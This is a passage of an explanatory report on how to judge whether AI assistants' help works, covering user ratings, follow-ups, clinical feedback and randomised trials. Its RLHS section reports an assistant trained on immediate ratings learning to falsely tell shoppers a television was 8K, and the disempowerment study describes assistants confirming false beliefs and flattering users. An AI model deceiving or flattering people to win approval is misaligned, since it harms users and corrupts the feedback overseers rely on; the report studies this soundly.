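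- **Reality distortion potential.** The assistant confirms doubtful beliefs or gives false information, for example by telling someone that a string of coincidences proves people are following them.
- **Value judgment distortion potential.** The user leaves moral judgments to the assistant, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- **Action distortion potential.** The user hands over decisions or actions that express their values, such as what to write to a partner, and sends the assistant's words as they stand.

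The grader rated each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and being in a vulnerable situation.

The researchers applied this to 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest and described what happened in those it flagged. Clio, Anthropic's analysis tool, then grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading people's conversations.

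In a check against human labels, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one severity level of the human rating, and the first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because there are only four levels, and a conversation that a person rated moderate and Opus rated severe would count as a match.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,140 of the 1.5 million. If the grader wrongly gave this label to one harmless conversation in 2,600, about half of the 1,140 would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

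The differences between topics are probably more reliable. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all use, so an overall average would mostly reflect conversations where this risk was small.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. For actions, they found such signs in 0.018% of conversations. These were mostly expressions of regret from people who had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and who came back to write things like "it wasn't me". For beliefs, they found signs in 0.048% of conversations that the person had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. Most of these people still held the belief.

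Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the thumbs-up rate for different kinds of conversation with the overall rate.

| Kind of conversation | Share of thumbs-ups |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, all three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
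| Signs of an actual distorted value judgment or action, often with regret | Well below average |

Ratings may depend on whether the user has noticed a problem. That would explain why people who had come to believe something false were still pleased with the conversation, while people who had sent the message and regretted it were not. The tenant who needed a reference and now regrets her letter's tone would be in the second group if she came back to complain.

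The study compared different conversations, so it doesn't show that the same people would have given a thumbs-up before they regretted anything. Someone who has just written "I regretted it instantly" would also be expected to give a thumbs-down. More seriously, nobody knows how these users would have rated a more careful reply. But if people generally noticed and disliked this behaviour, the ratings should have been lower than average, and they were higher. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area.

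In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common during 2025, especially from about June. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers couldn't attribute it to any one cause. Users may have become more willing to disclose their problems. Or, as the models improved, fewer people may have rated Claude to complain about simple mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the data.

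They also tested whether a reward model would favour this behaviour. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to bring it out, generated up to 32 replies to each, and had a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness choose the best. Giving the model more replies to choose from did not much change how often it chose a disempowering one. This is better than the users' ratings might suggest, though a developer would presumably want a reward model to select against such replies.

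### What the transcript leaves out

How a grader counts users who stop writing can affect the measured success rate more than the quality of the assistant does. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 conversations end with a sign of satisfaction, 50 end with a complaint and 750 just stop. If the grader ignores the silent ones, as a ratio of good to bad does, the success rate is 80%. If it counts silence as success, as Fin does, the rate is 95%. If it counts only clear signs of satisfaction, the rate is 20%. None of the three figures is obviously the right one.

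Transcripts also tend to end before the help has taken effect, so they can miss both good and bad outcomes. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only when a person returned to the same conversation and expressed it, and therefore consider their figures for actual harm a probable lower bound.

Finally, the grader may make the same mistakes as the assistant. Claude graded conversations with Claude, and GPT-5 graded conversations with ChatGPT. If the assistant relied on a housing rule that Parliament has since repealed, a grader trained on much the same text may well consider the letter correct. Using another company's model would probably help somewhat, but developers train their models on overlapping material. People who check the grades by reading only the transcript can miss the same mistakes. They can confirm that the grader recognised a thank-you or a complaint, but to find the mistake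 in the tenant's letter, they would have to look up the law or find out how the landlord replied.

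## Asking again after the help has been used

The simplest way to learn how the landlord replied is to ask the tenant after the landlord has had time to respond. Doctors and therapists have more experience with following up this way than AI companies do, so much of the evidence on whether it works comes from them.

### When to ask, and what

A follow-up question can come too early or too late. The morning after the chat, the tenant can say only whether she has sent the letter. Six months later, she may not remember which parts the assistant wrote. A better time to ask is when the deadline her letter gives the landlord, say fourteen days, has passed. The time help takes to show results varies, from the same evening for a recipe to several weeks for a job application. An assistant could ask the person when they expect to know whether the help worked.

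A company could instead wait for an event that suggests there is news, such as a related email or a new question on the same subject, so that it asks when people have something to report. But a landlord who ignores the letter sends no email, so the company would miss one of the most common ways for a letter to fail. It could cover that case by asking on a fixed date if no such event occurs.

Three questions would go a long way:

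1. Did you use it? A letter that the tenant never sent tells the company nothing about whether its letters work on landlords.
2. Did it work? A factual version, such as "How much of the deposit have you got back?", leaves less room for politeness than "Was the letter helpful?"
3. What do you need now? If the landlord refused, she may need to know how to make a claim.

She also needs a reminder of the original exchange, ideally the draft itself, since she may have rewritten half of it.

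The assistant should get the user's permission to follow up during the first conversation, when she can choose the date and how it contacts her. Since other people may see her phone, the message could say only that she asked for a reminder. To limit the burden, the company could follow up with only a random sample of users and stop after one unanswered message.

### BITE: two ratings of the same conversation

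Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a follow-up system for AI chats and tried it on people's everyday use. Their system, BITE, is an extension for the Chrome browser that works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It has four steps:

1. **First rating.** A language model sorts each conversation into one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping, homework or drafting emails, or into "other". If the conversation fits a topic, a pop-up asks the user to rate the response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, accuracy, relevance, trust, clarity and harmfulness. The user can ignore it.
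2. **Match.** When the user opens an email in Gmail, BITE sorts it by topic in the same way and compares its words with those of earlier chats on that topic.
3. **Second rating.** If the overlap is above 0.5, BITE shows the original request and response, asks whether the chat influenced what the person did, and asks whether they would now rate it differently.
4. **Consent.** BITE keeps a record of the sites the person visited between the chat and the email on their own computer. It asks each time whether they will share that stretch with the researchers.

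The overlap measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. It takes little enough computation to run in the browser, but it penalises differences in length. If a chat contains 300 distinct words and an email contains 100, the score can't exceed 100/300, or 0.33, even if every word in the email also appears in the chat. A landlord's "Fine, I'll pay on Friday" could never trigger a follow-up to a long conversation. The rule probably favours emails that reuse the assistant's text, which are better evidence that someone used the help than that it worked. Gebreegziabher and colleagues treat a match as a reason to ask, not as proof that the person acted on the chat.

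Asking for consent each time limits what the researchers receive, but BITE can find a match only by reading the emails a person opens. Asking the person a question on an agreed date would not require access to their email. Three participants wanted finer control even over the browsing record, such as approving individual web addresses.

### What changed between the ratings

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework. Participants rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how the second ratings differed from the first.

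| Dimension | Ratings that changed | Rose | Fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | above .1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | .045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | .068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | above .1 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | .083 |

Most changes were for the worse, including the rise in harmfulness. Only the change in trust was statistically significant at the usual .05 threshold. With five independent tests, at least one would reach that threshold about 23% of the time even if nothing had really changed.

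The p-values also look odd beside the counts. All 29 clarity ratings that changed went down. If each were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, this would happen less than once in 200 million attempts, yet the p-value is .068. The same test gives about this value for four people who all moved in one direction, so the researchers presumably compared each participant's averages. That would be the right method, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, but it means the 29 ratings may come from as few as four people.

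The study also had no comparison group. People often answer the same question differently on different days, and a rating that starts near the top has more room to fall than to rise. Asking whether someone would rate a response differently may itself encourage them to change their rating. If the researchers had also asked some people again after two days without a matching email, they could have estimated how much of the drop came from these causes.

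The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. Gebreegziabher and colleagues identify three reasons.

Some people tried the advice and saw the result. One participant followed a recipe from an LLM, needed YouTube to understand the confusing parts, and was disappointed with the meal. (This conversation wasn't among those rated in BITE.) Another used a suggested travel itinerary to choose sights and hotels but found its hotel prices less reliable.

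Others checked the answer against another source. One participant relied on ChatGPT and told colleagues about a workplace policy with complete confidence, until one of them pointed out that it had been repealed. The tenant may have no colleague who knows the rules and could catch a similar mistake.

The remaining reason was that people saw the exchange differently when they looked back at it. Answering the same questions repeatedly made one participant notice how readily the LLM affirmed what they said, and they decided to take its praise less seriously. Reflection could also raise a rating, as when a participant who had read several papers after discussing a school project decided that the response was more accurate and relevant than they had first thought.

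The study had eight participants, all frequent LLM users, so it can show that these things happen but not how often. It is better evidence that the method is workable than that first ratings are generally too high. BITE also missed conversations that participants had on their phones.

### Checks that clinicians already make

Medicine has a simple way to check whether a person understood the help they were given. In teach-back, a clinician asks the patient to explain the instructions in their own words and corrects any mistakes. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) examines the method in an emergency department, because patients often go home remembering little of what staff told them. According to *Teach-back*, a review by Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), the method improves patients' knowledge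 and ability to look after themselves, but health services have little guidance on how to adopt it.

Clinicians also use teach-back much less than they think. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a 2019 study in which trainee doctors believed they used it 60% of the time but used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time. An assistant wouldn't forget to check, and it could ask the tenant what she would say if the landlord claimed she had ruined the carpet. Her answer would show which parts of the letter she could defend. Some people would find the question patronising, though.

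Understanding doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The review *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* describes a heart failure programme that included teach-back. During the programme, the share of patients back in hospital within 30 days fell from 27.0% to 10.2%. But the programme changed several things at once, and most of the evidence in the review is observational or comes from local improvement projects. A study of teach-back alone found that patients who answered correctly in hospital were not significantly less likely to return within 30 days.

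In routine outcome monitoring, psychotherapy patients fill in a short questionnaire about their symptoms at regular intervals, and the therapist sees whether they are improving as expected. The main purpose is to spot patients who are "not on track" while there is still time to change the treatment.

*Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* summarises three early meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies. The first covered three studies in which only the therapist saw the scores. It found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, meaning the average patient whose therapist got feedback did better than about 65% of patients whose therapist didn't. In the second, which covered five studies, 12% of patients got worse and 45% improved with feedback, compared with 20% and 22% without it. The third covered twelve studies and found an effect of only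 0.10, meaning the average patient in the feedback group did better than about 54% of the comparison patients. This effect could not be shown at later follow-up. Feedback worked better when it was frequent and told people about progress or the lack of it.

A more recent paper, *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders*, reports a small to medium overall effect and says that feedback also makes patients less likely to drop out. It warns that many of the studies are small or of poor quality. In some of them, the measure of success wasn't independent of the scores that therapists watched during treatment. Those studies have a problem similar to that of thumbs-up ratings, since therapists may learn what improves the questionnaire scores as well as what helps the patient.

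### Whether checking is part of the help

The therapy studies treat asking as a way to improve care as well as measure it. The most striking evidence comes from cancer treatment. In *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring*, Basch, Deal and colleagues (2017) point out that clinicians miss the symptoms of people with advanced cancer up to half the time.

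*Remote Oncology Care* reports a trial at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, in which 766 patients having chemotherapy for advanced tumours received either usual care or usual care with a weekly email asking about 12 common symptoms. The system alerted a nurse if a patient reported a severe or worsening symptom, and doctors saw a summary at each visit. Quality of life improved for 34% of patients in the email group and 18% of those under usual care. Fewer patients in the email group visited an emergency department (34% compared with 41%), and median survival was longer (31.2 months compared with 26.0).

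UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Advanced cancer patients survive longer when given chance to report symptoms* quotes Basch's explanation that regular reports catch symptoms before they become severe. The trial took place at a single centre, and later results are mixed. *Examining the Effectiveness of Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes in People With Cancer* found survival data in only four of its 19 papers, two of them from Basch's trial. Of the other two, one reported a seven-month gain and one found no significant difference, though its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit.

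The trial compared usual care with a package of questions, alerts and summaries, so it can't show what effect the questions would have had alone. They probably mattered mainly because a nurse could act on the answers. If an assistant asks the tenant whether the landlord has paid and only records her "no", asking hasn't helped her. If it then explains how to make a claim, the question has led to more help.

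Following up can change the outcome it is meant to measure. A message on the deadline may remind the tenant to chase the landlord, so the company would measure the combined effect of the letter and the reminder. The company could isolate the reminder's effect by sending the message to a random subset of tenants and later calling all of them.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tracked outcomes more closely than most AI services. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' work as they type notes into a patient's electronic record, but the clinician makes every decision. The tool shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician can ignore, or a red warning that they must acknowledge.

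Michigan Public (2026) describes how a clinician named Njeri heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she says. This is about as good as one person's report of help can be, because she says exactly what changed and a specialist confirmed the defect. But it is still only her opinion that she would have missed it without the tool.

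Penda and OpenAI, which paid for the research, tested the tool more systematically in early 2025. Penda gave it to a random half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians with and without the tool, 39,849 in all. Several groups of people then judged the care.

| Who judged | What they judged | Result |
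|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with the tool | Its responses, by thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 94.5% thumbs-up, among the 12.5% of responses they rated |
| Clinicians with the tool | Its effect on their care, by survey | All 36 who replied (63%) said it improved quality |
| Independent doctors | Notes from a sample of 5,666 visits | 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment with the tool |
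| Patients, by telephone after 8 days | Whether they felt better | 3.8% did not with the tool and 4.3% did not without it, a difference that could be chance |

The doctors didn't know which clinicians had used AI Consult, but they could see only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement may be in record-keeping.

The calls also asked whether patients had gone to another pharmacy or clinic. Among patients whose clinician had prescribed medicines that a reviewing doctor judged inappropriate, 7.9% had sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues suggest that the answers depended on whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed, whether or not they needed it. Waiting eight days didn't remove this problem, because someone who recovers after an unnecessary antibiotic has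 no reason to think it was unnecessary.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial that made a larger effort to reach patients. It ran at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, with 103 clinicians and about 9,700 patients. Callers who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned on days 3 and 14, and tried again daily if nobody answered. The trial counted "treatment failures", such as coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or a missed diagnosis, rather than relying on how patients felt. Family doctors judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had used AI.

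Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% of those without it. After adjusting for the groups' uneven spread across clinics and for differences between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. But the margin of error ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more.

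Experts again judged the notes better with the tool, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. Patients' median satisfaction on the day was 4 out of 5 in both groups, which isn't surprising because patients never saw the tool.

Clinicians used only some of the advice, which may be one reason why better advice didn't clearly produce better health. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. Without this record, the company would have had trouble telling bad advice from good advice that people ignored.

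The trial could also have missed a modest benefit. Its designers planned for it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that checks notes. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000 patients. A company with millions of users has an advantage in detecting modest effects, but only if it can reach enough of those users to follow up.

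### Missing answers and hindsight

In Penda's first study, only 38.5% of the patients in the AI group answered the eight-day call, and 3.8% of those who answered weren't feeling better. The share of the whole group who weren't better would be about 1.5% if everyone who didn't answer was well, and 63% if none of them was. The true share is presumably much nearer 1.5%, but the answers alone can't prove it. Response rates were almost the same in both groups, which makes the comparison between them more reliable than either group's figure alone.

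Persistence helps a great deal. The later trial lost only 90 patients to follow-up, although it had excluded people who were unwilling or unable to take calls. Of those 90, 61 were in the AI group, and the trial recorded just 196 failures, so even a small loss can matter when the outcome is rare. In Basch's cancer trial, patients answered 73% of the prompts, according to American Health & Drug Benefits' *Proactive symptom self reporting extends survival in patients with metastatic cancer*. Those patients knew that a nurse might act on their answers, and a chatbot user who expects nothing to happen has less reason to reply.

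Hindsight also affects the people who do answer. A tenant who gets her money back may decide that a poor letter was excellent, and a tenant who doesn't may blame a sound letter. BITE's first rating records what people thought before they knew the result, but Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a lower second rating reflects better judgment, different expectations or hindsight. Asking for facts before opinions would help, and so would having someone qualified assess the letter without knowing the outcome.

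Even complete and accurate answers don't show what would have happened without the help. At Penda, 96% of patients said they were better, both with AI Consult and without it. Had the company given the tool to everyone, it might well have credited the tool for that result. In a trial of personal advice from a chatbot, the control group also gave much the same answers at follow-up as the people who had received the advice. A company that follows up only with the people it helped can't make this comparison.

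## Experiments that compare felt help with measured results

Randomised trials can provide the comparison that a follow-up question lacks. In some trials of AI assistance, researchers ask people how useful the help was and also measure a result that doesn't depend on opinion, such as an exam mark or the time taken to finish a task.

### Rating advice before the box is open

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that advises customers in an online shop. A typical customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants to pay as little as possible. Only the assistant can see the specifications of the three sets on offer, so the customer has to ask about them.

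If the shop asks her to rate the assistant at the end of the chat, she has to guess how the purchase will turn out. Liang and colleagues call the benefit she expects at that point the foresight value. The hindsight value is the benefit estimated from a model of the world that the conversation can't influence. Both are averages of the same utility *U* over the possible states of the world *s*, but they use different probabilities:

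foresight value = Σ *b*(*s*) *U*(*s*)

hindsight value = Σ *w*(*s*) *U*(*s*)

*b* is what the customer believes after the chat, and *w* is what the world model predicts. The assistant can raise the foresight value by recommending a better television or by making a bad one sound better, but only a better television raises the hindsight value.

The researchers gave each outcome a score. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one whose purchase doesn't meet her requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. If the cheapest 8K set costs $400 and she buys another 8K set for $500, she scores 400/500, or 0.8.

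Suppose the $500 set isn't 8K, but the assistant has made her 90% sure that it is. Her foresight value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.62, so she leaves happy, but her hindsight value is −1.

Liang and colleagues trained two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shop assistants to see what training on such ratings does. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and judged which of two shops had served them better. In ordinary RLHF, the larger model judged right after the conversation. In the researchers' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television was 8K. The table shows results for Llama 2, with satisfaction and utility both on a scale from −1 to 1.

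| When the simulated customer judged the service | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

During ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell sharply. The assistant learned to tell customers that a TV was 8K when it wasn't. In one example, the assistant trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the three TVs was 8K. The researchers found the same pattern when assistants recommended restaurants and online courses.

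The bottom row of the table suggests that the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. Liang and colleagues argue that its mistakes do little harm because the assistant can't influence them and so gains nothing by exaggerating.

They also work out how much a judge can miss by looking too early. Suppose each further step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, and the benefit at any step can vary by at most *R*. A judge who sees *N* steps ahead can then misjudge the difference between two assistants by at most

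γ^(*N*+1) *R* / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and *R* = 1, the limit is 9 for a judge who sees only the conversation, about 1.1 for one who also sees the next 20 steps, and about 0.05 for one who also sees the next 50.

Even in hindsight, though, the customer learns only about the item she bought. In one failure the researchers report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the machines had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the expensive one, and she bought it. She scored 770/950, or 0.81, and could not have learned about the cheaper machine from the outcome.

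Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 on 200 people recruited online. Each person had one shopping task and talked to one version. They decided whether to buy, rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the item or return it, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
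|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that used only the first ratings would have found almost no difference between the two assistants, with the misleading one slightly ahead. First ratings were correlated with utility among people who used the assistant trained with hindsight, but there was no detectable correlation among those who used the other. Ratings may therefore be quite informative about an honest assistant, but training on them can make them less informative.

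The participants didn't spend any money and were paid $1.10 for about five minutes. The chatbot's answers were written in advance, and the researchers chose what each person needed. Llama 2 and 3 are old and small by the standards of 2026.

The simulated outcomes were also easy to get right because the shop had a table of the facts. To judge a deposit letter this way, a company would have to simulate the landlord, and the simulator, like an LLM grader, might share the assistant's mistakes about the law. Liang and colleagues' argument applies only to exaggerations that an assistant learns to make.

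### Practice marks and exam marks

It can be hard to see whether someone has learned something. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, tested whether pupils could tell. The randomised trial ran at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes.

In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers divided the classes into three groups that differed only in what pupils could use while practising. One group had the textbook and their notes. Another had GPT Base, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a chat window much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but came with the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes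 and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

| | Textbook and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice mark (out of 100) | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam mark (out of 100) | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| How pupils thought they did in the exam | – | About the same as the textbook group | Better than the textbook group |

Pupils with GPT Base got 48% higher marks than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower marks in the exam. They didn't notice the loss, since their estimates of how much they had learned and how well they had done were statistically no different from the textbook group's. Pupils with GPT Tutor did about as well as the textbook group in the exam but thought they had done better. When asked how much exam time they would give up to have the AI, they offered about 3.7 minutes more than the textbook group did.

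Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, also reports that even high achievers were too optimistic. Teachers tended to make the opposite mistake and dismiss the advantages of AI, so asking them instead of the pupils wouldn't necessarily have given a more accurate answer.

The researchers considered two explanations for the lower exam marks. GPT Base may have misled pupils, since it was right only 51% of the time when asked for the answer to a practice problem, or pupils may have relied on it instead of thinking for themselves. On problems where GPT-4 often used the wrong method, GPT Base pupils did much worse in practice but showed little sign of extra harm on the matching exam problem. Many GPT Base pupils had also just pasted in the question or asked for the answer. Bastani and colleagues therefore concluded that pupils had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

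The practice mark is also an objective result, and the 48% gain was real. But a school that looked only at practice marks would have made the same mistake as its pupils, so an independent measure is useful only if it measures what the help was for. For homework, that is what a pupil can do alone. The exam came straight after practice, so the trial can't show how long the loss lasted.

The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 under a narrower title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The new title fits the results better, since the hints and solutions in GPT Tutor removed nearly all the harm.

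More recent evidence partly supports the trial's findings, though none of it repeats the trial. *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education* compared trainee teachers who prepared for class with generative AI with others who prepared by reading. The AI group's lesson designs scored lower on a scoring guide, but the group reported a better attitude to learning. The quasi-experiment lacked full random assignment, so the groups may have differed to begin with. FutureEd describes a working paper from June 2026, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as further evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work, but the paper had not been peer reviewed.

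Engagement and learning can also improve together. KQED reports on an autumn 2023 experiment with fewer than 200 Harvard students in an introductory physics course. The students learned more than twice as much in less time with an AI tutor as in their usual class, and they felt more engaged and motivated. A student's enthusiasm for an AI tutor is therefore poor evidence of whether it helped, unless someone also tests what the student learned.

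### Developers who felt faster

Experienced people may judge their tools better than pupils, who are beginners. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source software projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether the developer could use AI for each job. The developers completed 246 jobs, averaging about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mainly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

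For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected on average to need 76 minutes with AI. After the study, they believed it had taken 80 minutes, but it had actually taken 119. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting 61 minutes and machine learning researchers 62.

The developers themselves recorded how long they spent on each job, and these records contradicted the overall impression they reported at the end. They weren't bad at estimating time in general, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long the jobs took, but they misjudged the difference that AI made.

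Screen recordings help explain what happened. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and Becker and colleagues think people may have been trading speed for ease, though this is unproven.

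If so, the AI may have helped the developers, though not in the way they thought. Many kept using Cursor, and easier work is a real benefit. But both their opinions and their continued use would have misled an employer who bought the tool to get work done sooner.

The slowdown itself doesn't generalise far. These developers knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects also averaged over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warned that results may differ elsewhere and expected that better models might speed up even these developers. The tools date from early 2025, so the 19% figure is weak evidence of how tools in late 2026 affect speed.

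An earlier trial found the opposite effect. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers one complex task and estimated that three AI features cut the time it took by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. The developers in METR's study were badly wrong to think AI had saved them 20% of their time, but the same impression would have been about right for the Google engineers. Feeling a fifth faster therefore can't show whether AI actually saved someone time.

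### A case where the two partly agree

In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) report a trial in which early ratings matched the direction of the effect but not its size. They asked 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to set three career goals for the next month. One group had no support, another first answered written questions about their work and priorities, and a third first discussed the same topics for about 22 minutes with "Leon", a career coach that runs on Claude. Two weeks later, participants rated their progress.

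| | No support | Written questions | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recommend it, on the day (0 to 10) | 4.73 | 5.47 | 6.83 |
| Progress after two weeks (1 to 7) | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |

The groups came out in the same order both times, but the chatbot's lead over the written questions was 0.52 standard deviations in the same-day ratings and only 0.08 in progress, which could easily be chance. Anyone choosing between the two methods from the early ratings would have expected a clear benefit from the chatbot, even though people who used the written questions made nearly as much progress.

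Two weeks later, the ratings were much closer to the reported progress. The chatbot's lead over the written questions was no longer significant, and its lead over no support had shrunk from 0.86 standard deviations to 0.32, close to its 0.33 lead in reported progress. This supports asking for ratings late, but some of the agreement probably arose because people gave the later rating and the progress report in the same session, when a good mood may have raised both.

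The trial also has no objective measure. Participants rated statements such as "I feel like I am on track with my goal plan", and nobody checked whether they had, for example, applied for a job. The groups also had different kinds of goals. About 40% of the chatbot group's goals were unrelated to their careers, such as going to the gym, compared with 11% for the written questions and 13% for no support. The final analysis included only 323 of the 517 participants. Many dropped out of the written-questions group, which had to spend at least 20 minutes on the task, so those who stayed may have been unusually diligent. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed yet.

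The title credits accountability, meaning people's sense that they would have to answer to the chatbot for what they did. Chatbot users felt this more strongly than the other groups on the day, but the feeling faded, and after two weeks they no longer differed from the written-questions group. The statistical evidence that accountability led to progress is also weak. Schimpf and colleagues found such a link when they compared the chatbot with the written questions, but progress did not differ significantly between those groups. They found no link when they compared the chatbot with no support, although progress did differ significantly there. Expecting someone to check may still be part of what helps, as it may have been for Basch's cancer patients.

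### When impressions are likely to be wrong

People judge help by what they notice at the time, and this can mislead them for several reasons.

A developer does each job once, with AI or without it. To estimate how much time AI saved, they have to imagine doing it the other way, and they probably imagine it going much as they expected before they started. This would explain why METR's developers lowered their estimate of the time saved only from 24% to 20% after months of evidence. People can judge this more reliably when they do the same short task many times in both ways and can see a clock.

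Pupils mistake ease for learning. A pupil who gets an answer in ten seconds feels that the session is going well, while one who has been stuck for ten minutes may blame the textbook. But struggling is often how people learn to solve problems alone, and psychologists call such obstacles "desirable difficulties". The pupil's feeling reflects how smoothly practice went, but it doesn't reliably predict how they will do in the exam.

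This matters only when a person needs the skill. A tenant who just wants her money back has no reason to practise writing letters, so an assistant that makes the letter easy serves her better. But if the dispute reaches a hearing where she has to explain her case, she will need some of the understanding she would have gained by writing the letter herself.

**People can mistake effort for failure.** An assistant that asks the tenant for her contract makes her do more work than one that writes a confident letter at once. She may rate it lower for asking, even though it needs the contract to write a sound letter. A company that removed the questions to improve its ratings would be making the same mistake as the pupil who gives up on the textbook.

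People may not notice the drawbacks of an AI's help until later. In the shopping study, people's ratings of the misleading assistant fell sharply once they learned about the product. Some BITE users similarly revised their ratings after trying the advice. Asking again later can reveal drawbacks that people have since discovered, but not those they never find out about.

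## Wellbeing scales and a trial of personal advice

Much of the personal advice people ask assistants for can't be tested with an exam, as a pupil's learning can, or with a clock, as a developer's speed can. Someone who asks how to get on with a difficult father, or whether to leave a job, wants their life to go better. Researchers usually measure that with a wellbeing scale, a questionnaire that other researchers have checked against evidence such as clinicians' diagnoses.

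### What the scales ask

| Scale | What people report | Period | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5, from the World Health Organization | How often five positive statements were true, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed" | Last two weeks | 0 to 100, higher is better |
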